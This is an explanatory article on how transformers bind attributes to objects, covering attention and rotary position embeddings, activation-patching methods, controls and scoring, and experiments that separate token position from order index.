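# Swapping which attribute a transformer assigns to which object by editing its representations of position

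## How a transformer can keep attributes with their objects

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. When the text describes several things, a good prediction depends on keeping each description with the thing it describes. For example, the next word after "The square is green, the circle is blue. The circle is" should be "blue". Researchers call the model's internal record that an attribute (such as a colour) belongs to an object (such as a shape) a *binding*. They study bindings largely by changing some of the numbers the model computes while it processes the prompt, then checking whether it answers as though the square were blue and the circle green.

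### The binding problem

The problem of keeping attributes with their objects is older than language models. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, take it from psychology, where researchers ask how people recognise which features belong to which object. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) note in *Mixing Mechanisms* that it was also a central issue for the neural networks cognitive scientists used to model the mind in the 1980s.

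"The square is green, the circle is blue" and "the square is blue, the circle is green" contain the same words. If a model kept only the set of words in the prompt, its record would be the same for both sentences and would not show which shape is blue.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, turn this into a definition. Their *feature code* is a list of zeros and ones that records which features occur anywhere in a scene. Over the features square, circle, green and blue, both sentences have the feature code (1, 1, 1, 1). Their *object code* records which combinations occur. Over green square, blue square, green circle and blue circle, the first sentence has (1, 0, 0, 1) and the second has (0, 1, 1, 0). Anyone who has the object code can work out the feature code, but the feature code does not give back the object code. Binding, controlled for features, is then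 the information that a representation Z carries about the object code O once the feature code F is known:

I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

If our two sentences are equally likely, the feature code never varies, and the only information to recover is exactly one bit, which pairing holds. The set of words alone carries none of that information.

The same group measured this quantity in vision transformers, which divide an image into a grid of patches and represent each patch with a token. The single token that summarises the image held less than half of the binding information, while the patch tokens together held nearly all of it. This result may not carry over to sentences, but it gives some reason to look for bindings in the vectors of individual tokens before looking in any overall summary.

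### Bindings in the prompt and facts in the weights

One of Feng and Steinhardt's prompts places Alice in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and asks which city Bob lives in. To answer Bangkok, the model needs two pieces of information. It learned in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, and it stores that fact in its *weights*, the parameters that training sets and that stay the same for every prompt. The pairing of Bob with Thailand is specific to this prompt. The next prompt may put Bob in France, so the weights cannot hold the pairing, and the model has to construct it in its *activations*, the numbers it computes from the current text.

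A binding swap is therefore temporary. It alters activations during a single run but not the model's weights, so it doesn't affect later runs the way editing a fact in the weights does.

### The residual stream and attention heads

Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers that represents it. Each layer takes its input from this vector through a linear projection and adds its result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the *residual stream*. The stream has from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, whereas a single attention head often works in only 64 or 128. Different pieces of information about a token can thus occupy different directions in one vector, and what one layer writes stays there until a later layer removes it. Much of the editing work relies on this.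 If "blue" and the label that ties it to the circle occupy separate directions, an experimenter can change the label without changing the colour.

A layer consists of a multilayer perceptron, which transforms each token's vector separately, and attention heads, which carry information between tokens. Each position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions, a restriction that *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes as causal masking. In "the square is green", information can therefore move from "square" to "green" but not back. The model makes a prediction at every position, and its answer to a question is the prediction at the last token of the prompt, the *answer position*. The information that determines the colour has to reach that position through attention heads.

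A head does its work with three projections. From the residual vector x of the receiving token it computes a *query*, q = W_Q x. From the residual vector of each token j that it can draw on, it computes a *key*, k_j = W_K x_j, and a *value*, v_j = W_V x_j. The dot product q · k_j is large when query and key point the same way, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1:

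a_j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q · k_m / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, also introduced the scaling by √d. The head then mixes the values in these proportions, applies a final projection, and adds the result to the receiving token's stream. The query and keys determine which tokens the head takes information from, and the values determine what information it takes. Elhage and colleagues point out that the two are therefore completely separable.

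### A worked example with two items

Suppose that a head at the answer position has to pick one of two colours. The first item has the key (1, 0) and the value "green". The second has the key (0, 1) and the value "blue". The question about the circle has produced the query (0, 4). Without the scaling, the scores are 0 and 4. Since e⁰ = 1 and e⁴ ≈ 54.6, the second item gets 54.6 / 55.6 of the attention, about 98%, and the head copies a mixture that is nearly all "blue". (Dividing the scores by √2, as the full formula requires, would still leave about 94%.)

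| Change | Query | Keys (first, second) | Values (first, second) | Attention on second item | Mostly copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 4) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | green, blue | 98% | blue |
| Exchange the keys | (0, 4) | (0, 1), (1, 0) | green, blue | 2% | green |
| Exchange the values | (0, 4) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | blue, green | 98% | green |
| Change the query | (4, 0) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | green, blue | 2% | green |
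| Change query and keys | (4, 0) | (0, 1), (1, 0) | green, blue | 98% | blue |
| Exchange keys and values | (0, 4) | (0, 1), (1, 0) | blue, green | 2% | blue |

Exchanging the keys moves the head's attention to the first item, which still holds "green". Exchanging the values leaves the attention on the second item, which now holds "green". Both edits produce the same answer, so an experimenter cannot tell from the answer alone whether the edit changed the keys or the values.

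Changing the query and the keys together restores "blue", because the second item's new key (1, 0) matches the new query (4, 0). The output depends only on how the query and keys match, so a large edit to both can have no visible effect.

The clean result depends on keys that do not overlap. If the first item's key is instead (0.6, 0.8), which has the same length but points partly in the second key's direction, the second item's share of the attention drops from 98% to 69%. Longer lists also dilute the attention. With twenty items whose keys are all perpendicular, an equally strong match gives the right item about 74%. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) treats keys as roles, values as the fillers of those roles, and attention as a soft way of fetching a filler by its role. Dhayalkar adds that the analogy works best when keys are close to perpendicular and attention falls on few tokens,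 but is only approximate in real models.

The arithmetic does not specify what the two coordinates stand for. The second could mean "belongs to the circle" or "comes second in the list". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) faced a similar question in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a passage about Aunt Sally that breaks off after a second "Aunt". The model adds "Sally", and an earlier analysis had shown that it attended to the first "Sally". They thought this explained little because it did not show why the model attended there. When they split the match between query and key into components, they found that one for names in general and one for names of aunts and uncles both contributed. Likewise, a head that attends to "blue" could be matching on the circle's name or on its position.

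### Token position and order index

"Position" can mean a word's *token position*, which is its place in the sequence of tokens, or its *order index*, which is the place of its object-attribute pair among the pairs. If every word and the comma count as one token each, "circle" is the seventh token of "the square is green, the circle is blue", and it belongs to the second pair. Adding "I will find out that" to the front makes "circle" the twelfth token but leaves its order index unchanged, because it is still in the second pair. This filler phrase comes from Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*.

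The literature uses "position" for both token position and order index, which can make compatible findings look contradictory. Feng and Steinhardt list "position independence" among the properties of binding, meaning independence from token position. In their account, a model matches object and attribute by a shared abstract label, called a binding ID, wherever the two appear in the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "positional mechanism" to mean that a model finds the answer by order index, for example by going to the second pair. A label that encodes "second" fits both descriptions. Dai and colleagues call the order index an ordering ID and define it by order of mention alone, whether or not the text relates the object to the attribute.

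On its own, a transformer's attention formula treats a sequence as a set, so designers add a position encoding, which counts tokens either from the start of the text or back from the current token. Golovneva, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Contextual Position Encoding* that no standard encoding counts pairs, words or sentences, which vary in length. They also show why token counts are a poor substitute. Suppose an attention head must find the last token of some type. Tokens of that type get an advantage of Δ in the attention score, and the position encoding adds an advantage of at least δ for each step closer to the end, so that the latest of several candidates scores highest. If that token is more than Δ/δ steps back, an irrelevant token at the very end outscores it.

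That argument concerns a single attention step that has separate terms for content and position. Over several steps, a transformer can build its own order index. *Contextual Counting* (2024) trained a small model without position encoding to count the 1s in a given region of a sequence. Each 1 attended only to the delimiters before it, and its region's number then appeared as the main direction of variation in the value vectors. Commas could serve as delimiters in our sentence, though a toy model trained on one task is weak evidence about how large language models count.

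The two quantities may also be in different places. In many models, rotary embedding adds token position by altering the query and key projections. Kamath and colleagues note that attention scores in such models depend on positional information that is absent from the residual stream. Editing only the residual stream does not change that information.

### Why researchers patch activations

To find out whether a vector encodes the order index, a researcher can train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. If the probe predicts the index well on new examples, the vector contains that information. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount how researchers used probes to find many kinds of information in activations between 2016 and 2019, and they caution that deciding what can be concluded from its presence takes care.

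Experiments support this caution. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) deleted several linguistic properties, one at a time, from a language model's activations and measured how well the model still predicted words. Deleting one property, which a probe had recovered with 76% accuracy, cut word-prediction accuracy to 7%, while deleting another, which the probe had recovered with 85% accuracy, left it at 94%. The paper concluded that a network does not necessarily use a property that a probe can recover accurately. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe for true and false statements and found that the features closest to the probe's direction are not necessarily the ones that drive the model's answers. Selecting features by how active they were, as well as by their closeness to that direction, changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as selecting by closeness alone.

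*Activation patching*, also known as an interchange intervention, tests use directly. It takes two prompts. The *donor prompt* supplies an activation, and the *host prompt* is the one whose run the experimenter edits. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the procedure with landmarks:

1. Run the model on the donor prompt, "The Louvre is in", and save its activations.
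2. Run it on the host prompt, "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite a chosen activation with the saved one.
3. Compare the scores of "Paris" and "Rome" with those of the unedited host run.
4. Repeat for other layers, tokens or components.

If the output shifts towards "Paris", the inserted activation caused the shift, because the host prompt, the weights and everything upstream of the edit are unchanged. A probe is an external classifier, so it can detect information that no later layer uses. Patching, by contrast, changes the answer only if the model's own later layers respond to the inserted activation.

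Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied both probing and patching to a vision transformer that they had trained to count objects. They removed one object from a two-object image, then replaced the remaining object's vector with its vector from the two-object run. In the middle layers this changed the count from 1 to 2, although the object looked the same in both images and a probe could recover the total only weakly from such vectors. In the final layers a probe recovered the total from object tokens with more than 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens had no effect. So a probe can miss information that the model uses and can also find information that it doesn't use. Dai and colleagues saw the same risk for binding. After finding a direction in activation space along which the order index increases, they noted that it might not affect the model's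 answers, and then edited it.

A successful patch shows that an activation was sufficient to shift the answer in that host run, but not that it was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical output that requires two components, A and B. Copying a working A into a failing run doesn't restore the output, because B is still missing, but corrupting A in a working run breaks it. If either component is enough on its own, copying in A restores the output and corrupting A doesn't break it. In real models, when an experimenter disables one attention head, others sometimes partly compensate. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the other heads made up about 70% of the lost effect. A weak effect from patching one component is therefore poor evidence that the component plays no part.

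The size of the edit matters too. An experimenter may replace one head's output, the residual stream at one layer, or, as Feng and Steinhardt do, a token's vectors at all layers at once. They also hold the other context tokens' vectors fixed. Otherwise a new vector at "green" would alter the vectors of every later token that attends to it, and the experimenter could no longer tell where the relevant information had been.

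Patching reveals only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if the host is the Colosseum sentence, patching from an Italian translation of it locates where the model represents the language, while patching from the Louvre sentence locates where it represents the landmark. To locate a binding, the experimenter needs a donor that pairs its objects and attributes differently from the host. If the donor also contains different colours, a changed answer may show only that the patch carried over a new colour.

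## Choosing prompts, controls and scores for a binding swap

Most binding experiments use short texts that a program generates from a template. Gur-Arieh and colleagues define a template as a function of a table whose rows are groups of words that belong together, the word to ask about, and the word that answers the question. A template can turn the row (Ann, pie) into either "Who loves pie?" or "What does Ann love?" The experimenter can generate hundreds of prompts that differ only in their pairings, their order or their question.

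### The usual tasks

The capital-city prompts about Alice and Bob belong to a family that pairs people with places, foods or occupations. Most of these templates put the object and its attribute in the same sentence, so a model might bind them by grammar alone. Feng and Steinhardt therefore include a version that lists both names, then both countries, and uses "respectively" to match them.

A second family of prompts describes the contents of boxes. The model reads "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and completes "Box Z contains the". Dai and colleagues use seven such pairs per prompt. The attribute comes first here, so causal masking lets information flow from "coffee" to the box's letter but not back. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds operations such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", so the initial list alone no longer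 determines the answer.

Key-value lists remove most of the grammar from a prompt. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, present lines of the form "entity: value", then a block of distractor tokens, then a question about one entity. They can vary the number of pairs and the length of the distractor block separately.

Other tasks give each object several features. In one task from Feng and Steinhardt, Carol from Italy likes arts, Samuel from Italy likes swimming, and a different Carol, from Japan, likes hunting. The model has to use both the name and the country to find the hobby.

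Nearly all these tasks use single-token words. Dai and colleagues draw from pools of 224 such objects and 523 such names. With one-token words, the edit has a single location, the host and donor stay aligned token by token, and the model's next-token prediction is its whole answer. Feng and Steinhardt also have a task whose attributes are biographies about a sentence long, and they did not expect their attribute edits to work there. Even with one-token objects, they found binding information on the token immediately after the object as well, so they edit both tokens.

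### Matching a host with a donor

Some earlier researchers made their second prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of the key words. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared this with replacing those words with similar ones of equal length. One test used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should be completed with "Mary". In ordinary runs, the heads that copy the name gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. With noise, they split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" kept the original pattern but swapped the names' roles. Zhang and Nanda recommended replacement because it produces a prompt the model could normally receive.

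Patching reveals only what differs between the two prompts, so *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, says the second prompt essentially defines the task. The study uses one kind of donor prompt that changes the correct option's letter and another that changes its content. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists patching correlated variables together as one of the method's main risks.

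Suppose the host is "The square is green, the circle is blue. The circle is" and the donor is the same list followed by "The square is". If patching changes the answer from "blue" to "green", the patch may have carried over the square's name, its place in the list, or the word "green". Each would produce the same answer, so the result doesn't favour any of them. Several things can safely differ between the prompts if each would produce a different answer. Tang and colleagues shuffle the phrases in their donor and also replace all its objects. The host doesn't contain the donor's answer, so if a patch switches the model's answer to another of the host's own objects, it must have carried something other than the donor's answer.

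There is also a statistical reason to keep the prompts close. The effect of one component can depend on what the rest of the model is doing. Let Y(P, Q) be the output score when the model runs on prompt P with one component's activation taken from prompt Q, and let H and D be host and donor. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, define the interaction as

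[Y(D, D) − Y(D, H)] − [Y(H, D) − Y(H, H)]

The first bracket is the component's effect while everything else processes the donor, and the second is its effect while everything else processes the host. They prove that the difference is bounded by how far apart the two prompts' activations are and how nonlinear the later layers are. When they ranked attention heads by each bracket, the two rankings correlated at 0.996 for prompts that differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. In the John-and-Mary task with unrelated names in the second prompt, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Both prompts in a binding swap are valid, so an experimenter can patch in both directions and check whether the results agree.

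### Predicting the answer in advance

The table below uses the same host, "The square is green, the circle is blue. The circle is", which the unedited model completes with "blue". The experimenter replaces the vector at the answer position with the donor's, at a layer where the model has identified the item but has not yet retrieved its colour. Each column except the last covers one way the vector might identify the item, assuming it is the only one. The last covers the case where the patch just carries over the donor's answer.

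| Donor prompt | Token position | Order index | Object's name | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The square is green, the circle is blue. The square is | green | green | green | green |
| The circle is blue, the square is green. The circle is | green | green | blue | blue |
| I will find out that the circle is blue, the square is green. The circle is | blue | green | blue | blue |
| The circle is green, the square is blue. The square is | blue | blue | green | blue |

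The first donor is the uninformative one described above. In the second, the circle's colour is the fourth token and belongs to the first pair. The host's fourth token is "green", which is also the colour in its first pair, but its circle is blue. The third donor adds five filler tokens, which push the circle's colour to the ninth token, where the host has "blue". Only a model that uses order index should answer "green". The fourth donor does the same for the object's name.

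Token position here means a count from the start of the text. A model that counted back from the answer position would give the same answers in all four rows as one that used the order index, because filler at the front does not change the distance to the end. To separate those two, the filler has to go between the list and the question: "The square is green, the circle is blue. I will find out that the circle is". Here "blue" is nine tokens back from the answer position. Nine tokens back from the host's answer position is "green", so counting back predicts "green", while order index, name and the donor's answer all still predict "blue".

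With only two colours, some of the explanations must predict the same colour as each other in any given row. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use longer lists, in which three such signals can each point to a different item.

### Freezing later activations or recomputing them

After an edit within the list, the experimenter can freeze the list's later vectors, as Feng and Steinhardt do, or let the model recompute them. Either way, the model then processes the question using the edited list.

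The result can reverse depending on whether the experimenter freezes the colour representations or lets the model recompute them after the edit. Suppose the model copies one order label from "square" to "green" and another from "circle" to "blue", and the experimenter swaps the labels at the shapes before the model copies them. If the experimenter freezes the colours, "green" keeps the label "first" while "square" now has "second", so the square matches "blue" and the pairs swap. If the model recomputes the colours, they receive the new labels and each shape matches its old colour again, so the answer stays the same even though the model uses the labels.

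Freezing tests what each vector in the list contributes when the model uses it to process the question, while recomputing tests the total effect of the change, including its effect on how the model represents the rest of the list. However, freezing creates a set of vectors that no ordinary prompt would produce together. At the answer position there are no later prompt tokens to freeze, and the later layers must recompute for the edit to have any effect. *Path patching*, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe, is an intermediate method in which the edit reaches one chosen later component without changing the inputs to the others. It can show whether one head affects another directly or through a third.

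### Scoring the answers

*Accuracy* is the share of prompts on which the model ranks the right attribute highest, and its chance level depends on the number of candidates. Ravulapalli and Chadha compare all the values in their pool, so a random guess is right 4% of the time. A random guess among only the K different values in the prompt is right 1/K of the time. An edit that erases the binding but leaves the model able to tell which values are in the prompt should therefore give about 50% accuracy on two-pair prompts.

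Feng and Steinhardt prefer *calibrated accuracy*, because their models favour attributes that appear later in the text, whichever object the question names. For each slot in the list, they take the median log probability over all prompts and questions and subtract it before comparing. For example, the first and second colours might get log probabilities of −1.5 and −1.0 when the question is about the first object, and −3.0 and −0.5 when it is about the second. The second colour has the higher raw score both times. The medians are −2.25 and −0.75, and after subtraction the right colour scores higher for both questions. The correction doesn't use the correct answers, so it cannot supply the binding. However, it can give a perfect score to a model that would have printed the same colour for both questions.

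The *logit difference* is more sensitive to partial effects. Logits are the model's raw scores for each token before it turns them into probabilities. If d is the logit of "green" minus the logit of "blue", the normalised form that Zhang and Nanda use becomes

(d_edited − d_host) / (d_donor − d_host)

The score is 0 if the edit did nothing and 1 if it moved the model fully to the donor's preference. In the table's second and third rows, host and donor give the same answer, so the denominator is close to zero and the experimenter needs another reference, such as a prompt in which the colours are actually exchanged. Zhang and Nanda, and a year later Heimersheim and Nanda, recommended logit differences over probabilities, partly because the same rise of 2 in a logit can raise the probability by 1 or 40 percentage points, depending on where it starts. Dai and colleagues use "logit difference"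 differently, to mean the change in a single token's logit between the unedited and edited runs.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines *interchange intervention accuracy* as the share of edited runs in which the model gives the answer that a stated hypothesis predicts. One set of runs therefore has a separate score for each column of the table. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) applies a similar standard to a benchmark that fixes the donor for every host, so that competing methods are tested on the same pairs. Dai and colleagues also report the share of answers that goes to each attribute after the edit, which they call "logit flip".

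These last two scores matter because accuracy on the original answer can fall for reasons other than a swap. Suppose a model correctly answers 100 prompts with three pairs each, and an edit meant to give every object the next object's colour reduces that accuracy to zero. The model may have chosen the intended colour every time, split its answers evenly between the intended colour and the third colour, or given a word that isn't a colour. The logit difference has the same weakness. If d is −4 in the host and 4 in the donor, an edit that makes the two colours equally likely scores 0.5, just like a genuine half-swap. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits for this reason.

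In their three-pair test, Feng and Steinhardt count only answers that follow the intended rotation. Shifting every object's label forward by one should give each object the next attribute, while shifting every attribute's label forward by one should give each object the previous attribute. They also ask about every object, which reveals when an edit overwrites one binding instead of exchanging two, as when the square becomes blue but the circle stays blue.

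### Controls

The simplest control replaces the edit with a random vector of equal length. If that changes the answers just as often, the size of the disturbance explains the effect. This control is easy to pass, though, because in a space of thousands of dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any direction that the later layers use. Patching in real activations from an unrelated place, which *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends, is a harder test. For edits to attention heads, the equivalent control edits an equal number of randomly chosen heads, preferably from the same layers, because a head's depth limits what it can affect.

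Another check is to combine two edits that should cancel. Exchanging the labels of the objects should swap the pairs, and so should exchanging the labels of the attributes, so doing both should restore the original answers. If each edit worked by damaging the model, we would expect the two together to damage it more.

Researchers sweep across layers, positions and prompt pairs, and the best of many results will look good partly by luck, as Lincroft and colleagues note. Selection therefore needs a control too, and Dai and colleagues chose their layer on a separate development set. The model also needs to answer both the host and donor prompts correctly before the edit. Otherwise, a changed answer is weak evidence that the edit swapped the binding.

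An edit can pass all these checks and still work by a route that the model does not ordinarily use. Grant and colleagues showed that common edits, including a replication of Feng and Steinhardt's, move activations outside their natural range. This is harmless where the difference does not affect later layers, but it can also activate dormant computations. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such dormant pathways in four language models and tried to detect edits that worked by activating them. Measuring the edited vector's distance from its nearest natural neighbours did not help; on a pronoun task, this scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. A better test held later neurons within the ranges they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, and checked whether the model still gave the edited answer. That test scored at least 0.82 when the pathway pushed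 individual neurons out of range, but was unreliable when only their combination was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons outside their ordinary range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a task involving singular and plural verbs, using a search that Liu and Chen deliberately barred from the model's main directions of variation. They did not test binding, so the rate for binding swaps is unknown.

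## Testing whether token position or order in the list carries the binding

A model could retrieve the circle's colour by its token position or by its place in the second pair in the list. In many models, attention applies token position separately from content, so an experimenter can test the first possibility without altering any stored vector.

### Rotary position embeddings

These models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RoFormer*. Each attention head divides its query and key vectors into blocks of two coordinates and turns each block through an angle proportional to the token's position. For block i at position n, the rotation matrix (with a semicolon between its rows) is

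R_n,i = [cos nθ_i, −sin nθ_i ; sin nθ_i, cos nθ_i]

The full matrix R_n has these small matrices along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. For a query q at position m and a key k at position n, the attention score before the softmax is

s = (R_m q) · (R_n k) / √d = qᵀ R_(n−m) k / √d

The two rotations cancel except for their difference, so for a given query and key the score depends only on how far apart the tokens are. Written out block by block, it is

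s = (1/√d) Σ_i |q_i| |k_i| cos(φ_i + (n − m)θ_i)

where φ_i is the angle from the query's block to the key's block before rotation. The blocks turn at very different speeds. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, give the standard range as 1 radian per token for the fastest block and about 1/10,000 of a radian for the slowest.

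RoPE rotates queries and keys afresh at every layer, but it doesn't rotate values or add anything to the residual stream. Feng and Steinhardt point out that this makes a new kind of edit possible. After the model has processed the list, the experimenter replaces R_n with R_n* for one stored activation:

qᵀ R_(n−m) k / √d → qᵀ R_(n*−m) k / √d

The key before rotation, the value and the residual vector stay the same, but later tokens attend to the activation as though it were at position n*. This edit would not work with absolute position embeddings, which mix position into the residual stream at the start.

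For example, take a single block with θ = 0.1 and a query and key of length 1 that point the same way. With the question at position 20 and the key at position 5, the score (ignoring √d) is cos(−1.5), or about 0.07. Changing the key's index to 15 raises the score to cos(−0.5), or about 0.88.

### Moving the objects and the attributes

Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA-30b with two-pair versions of the capital-city prompts. The first sentence is "Alice lives in the capital city of France", and the second is "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand". If every word and full stop is one token, the two names are nine tokens apart. They moved Alice's activations one token later and Bob's one token earlier, repeating this until the names had swapped positions. At each step they asked the model questions about both people. They then did the same with the countries.

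Moving the names left the average log probabilities almost unchanged. Moving the countries had a small effect that grew gradually, and whichever country moved later in the text gained probability. If token position alone carried the binding, the answers should have switched completely by the end of each sweep. Halfway through, when both names were at almost the same apparent position, the model should have been unable to distinguish them.

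The result also held in LLaMA-65b on a harder task. The model had to work out that Elizabeth, who lives in the capital of France, lives in Paris, and then find the colour that "the person living in Paris" likes.

Some of these edited prompts could not exist as text because two activations can share a position. An unnatural edit can work through a dormant pathway, but that risk is small here because this edit had almost no effect.

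This may be because the move barely rotates the slowest blocks. A move of nine tokens turns the fastest block by 9 radians, almost one and a half full turns, but the slowest by only 0.0009 radians. A head that uses slow blocks to match the name in the question with the name in the list would therefore give nearly the same score after the move. Barbero and colleagues found that Gemma 7B relies mostly on its slow blocks, which they suspect carry meaning. A few heads use the fast blocks to attend to a fixed relative position, such as the previous token. They found similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, though nobody has shown that the heads that retrieve attributes in LLaMA-30b work this way.

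The experiment does not rule out that the order index carries the binding. The model computed each activation while the prompt was in its original order, so if Alice's activations contain a label meaning "first", the label moves with them.

### Is the drift towards later positions a bias?

Feng and Steinhardt call the drift a position-dependent bias, an artefact to correct for rather than evidence that position carries the binding. They give two reasons. First, RoPE tends to reduce attention to distant tokens, so a country moved closer to the question should gain attention. Second, an experimenter can correct for the drift without knowing the right answers, either by subtracting each attribute's median log probability or by giving all the attributes the same position.

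The second reason is stronger. A bias should help the later country whichever person the question names, while a change in binding should help it for one question and hurt it for the other. The table shows the difference with invented log probabilities for a case where France starts first and ends up second.

| Case | Alice: Paris | Alice: Bangkok | Bob: Paris | Bob: Bangkok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
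| Original positions | −0.5 | −3.0 | −3.0 | −0.5 |
| Countries moved, bias only | −0.2 | −3.3 | −2.7 | −0.8 |
| Countries moved, position carries binding | −3.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −3.0 |

In the first two rows, the model's preference for Paris over Bangkok is 5 higher when the question is about Alice than when it is about Bob, while in the third row it is 5 lower. Subtracting medians restores the right answers in the second row but leaves the third row wrong, so calibration would not hide a real swap. The drift in LLaMA-30b matches the second row, because the later attribute gained probability regardless of its binding.

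Calibration can also hide a bias large enough to change the answer that the model prints, but the drift here was small.

The explanation based on RoPE's decay is weaker. Su and colleagues listed decay with distance among the properties of RoPE, but Barbero and colleagues showed that the decay depends on the query and key. It appears when both are constant vectors that already point the same way. If they are random and independent, the expected score is zero at every distance. Barbero and colleagues also proved that for any query and any chosen distance, some key gets its highest score at that distance. In the single-block example above, if the key starts 1.5 radians ahead of the query, moving it from position 5 to position 15 lowers the score from 1 to 0.54. So RoPE alone doesn't guarantee that a later attribute will gain attention.

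Transformers nonetheless often favour some positions regardless of content. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses simplified networks with one attention head per layer. Causal masking favours early tokens increasingly with depth, because later tokens draw on them both directly and through the tokens in between. Relative position encodings such as RoPE counteract this by favouring nearby tokens. Feng and Steinhardt changed only the rotations and froze the list's activations, so their sweep probably captured mainly the bias towards nearby tokens. They did not predict the size of the drift from RoPE's parameters, which would have been a stronger test of their explanation. The evidence supports calling the drift a bias, meaning that it doesn't depend on the question, but its cause remains open.

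### Separating order index from token position

Even if the label moves with the activation, it might encode the token position where the model first read the word. Dai and colleagues tested this at the token that names the object in the question, checking whether the direction they had found for order index actually tracked token position.

One control put filler of different lengths before the list, from "OK" to "There is no particular reason". The value along the direction correlated highly with order index and almost not at all with the length of the filler. Both correlations are Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities always rise together and near 0 when they show no such tendency. This rules out a token count from the start of the text, but not one from the start of the list, because the filler moves the whole list together.

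A second control held token position fixed while the order index varied, by repeating a stock phrase. The following two lists illustrate the method:

- The PC is in Box Z, the PC is in Box Z, the bell is in Box F.
- The PC is in Box Z, the bell is in Box F, the map is in Box H.

Box F in the first list and Box H in the second have the same token position and both belong to the third phrase, but Box F is the second distinct box and Box H is the third. When Dai and colleagues analysed only objects matched in this way, they still found a direction along which order increased, with a layout similar to the original. A count of tokens or commas from the start of the list could not produce this, because it would be the same for both boxes. However, the stock phrase appears twice in the first list and once in the second, so the direction could partly reflect repetition. The comparison was also visual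 and did not test whether the model used the direction.

A third control tested whether the model uses token position or order. Dai and colleagues inserted a long run of interjections ("ah, ah, ...") after the first pair, which pushed all the later pairs beyond the original end of the list. They then moved the first object along the order direction, which normally makes the model give it a later object's attribute. If one step along the direction meant "a few tokens later", it should now have pointed to an "ah" and failed to retrieve the second attribute, but the edit worked about as well as before.

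Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that much heavier padding, up to 10,000 tokens of filler in a longer list, blurred the order signal for most of the early items.

### Order without binding

In all these prompts, each object belongs with the attribute beside it, so a label for order would have the same values as a label for binding. Dai and colleagues separated the two by rewriting the lists so that no object was in a box. One example begins "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E" and then describes a bell and Box F as scattered around. The apple and Box E still come first among the objects and boxes, but the apple is no longer in the box.

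They then measured how well the attributes' values along the order direction correlated with those of the corresponding boxes. The correlation was only slightly lower than in the original lists. The small drop may mean the direction contains a little information about the relation, but it mostly encodes order.

So the model records order whether or not the text binds anything. When a sentence puts the bell in Box F, the bell and the box already have matching order labels, which the model can use to retrieve one from the other. This would explain how an order index can serve as a binding ID without the model creating a new label for each relation. But matching labels on two words do not by themselves show that the model has bound them. The model needs some other information to distinguish "the bell is in Box F" from a text that merely mentions both.

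This work covered only activations in the question, so it left open how the model records order in the list. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) addressed this using short stories in which three people or things each have up to four attributes. For example, Brad, Gary and James each have a city where they were born, one where they live, one they love and one they dislike. In Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, a linear probe could recover both the person's order index and the relation's index from the activation at each city.

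Some of the stories interleaved the objects, giving one country each for a window, a glass and a keyboard before giving a second country for the window. The probe still recovered the object index of that second country well. An attribute therefore seems to take the index of the object it belongs to, regardless of its own place among the attributes. This goes beyond the unrelated-sentence result, in which order alone was enough to produce matching labels.

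In another test, Dai and colleagues shuffled the attributes of the second and third objects. A probe trained on the shuffled stories still predicted the indices in the original stories, and vice versa, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of around 0.8. They take this as evidence that the relation index reflects the order in which the story introduced the relations, not the order of the words. But their templates always introduce the relations in the same order, so a probe that relied on the meaning of "born in" or "lives in" could also predict the indices. They also found that relations with similar meanings had similar representations in this space. This objection applies less to the object index, because the names vary from story to story.

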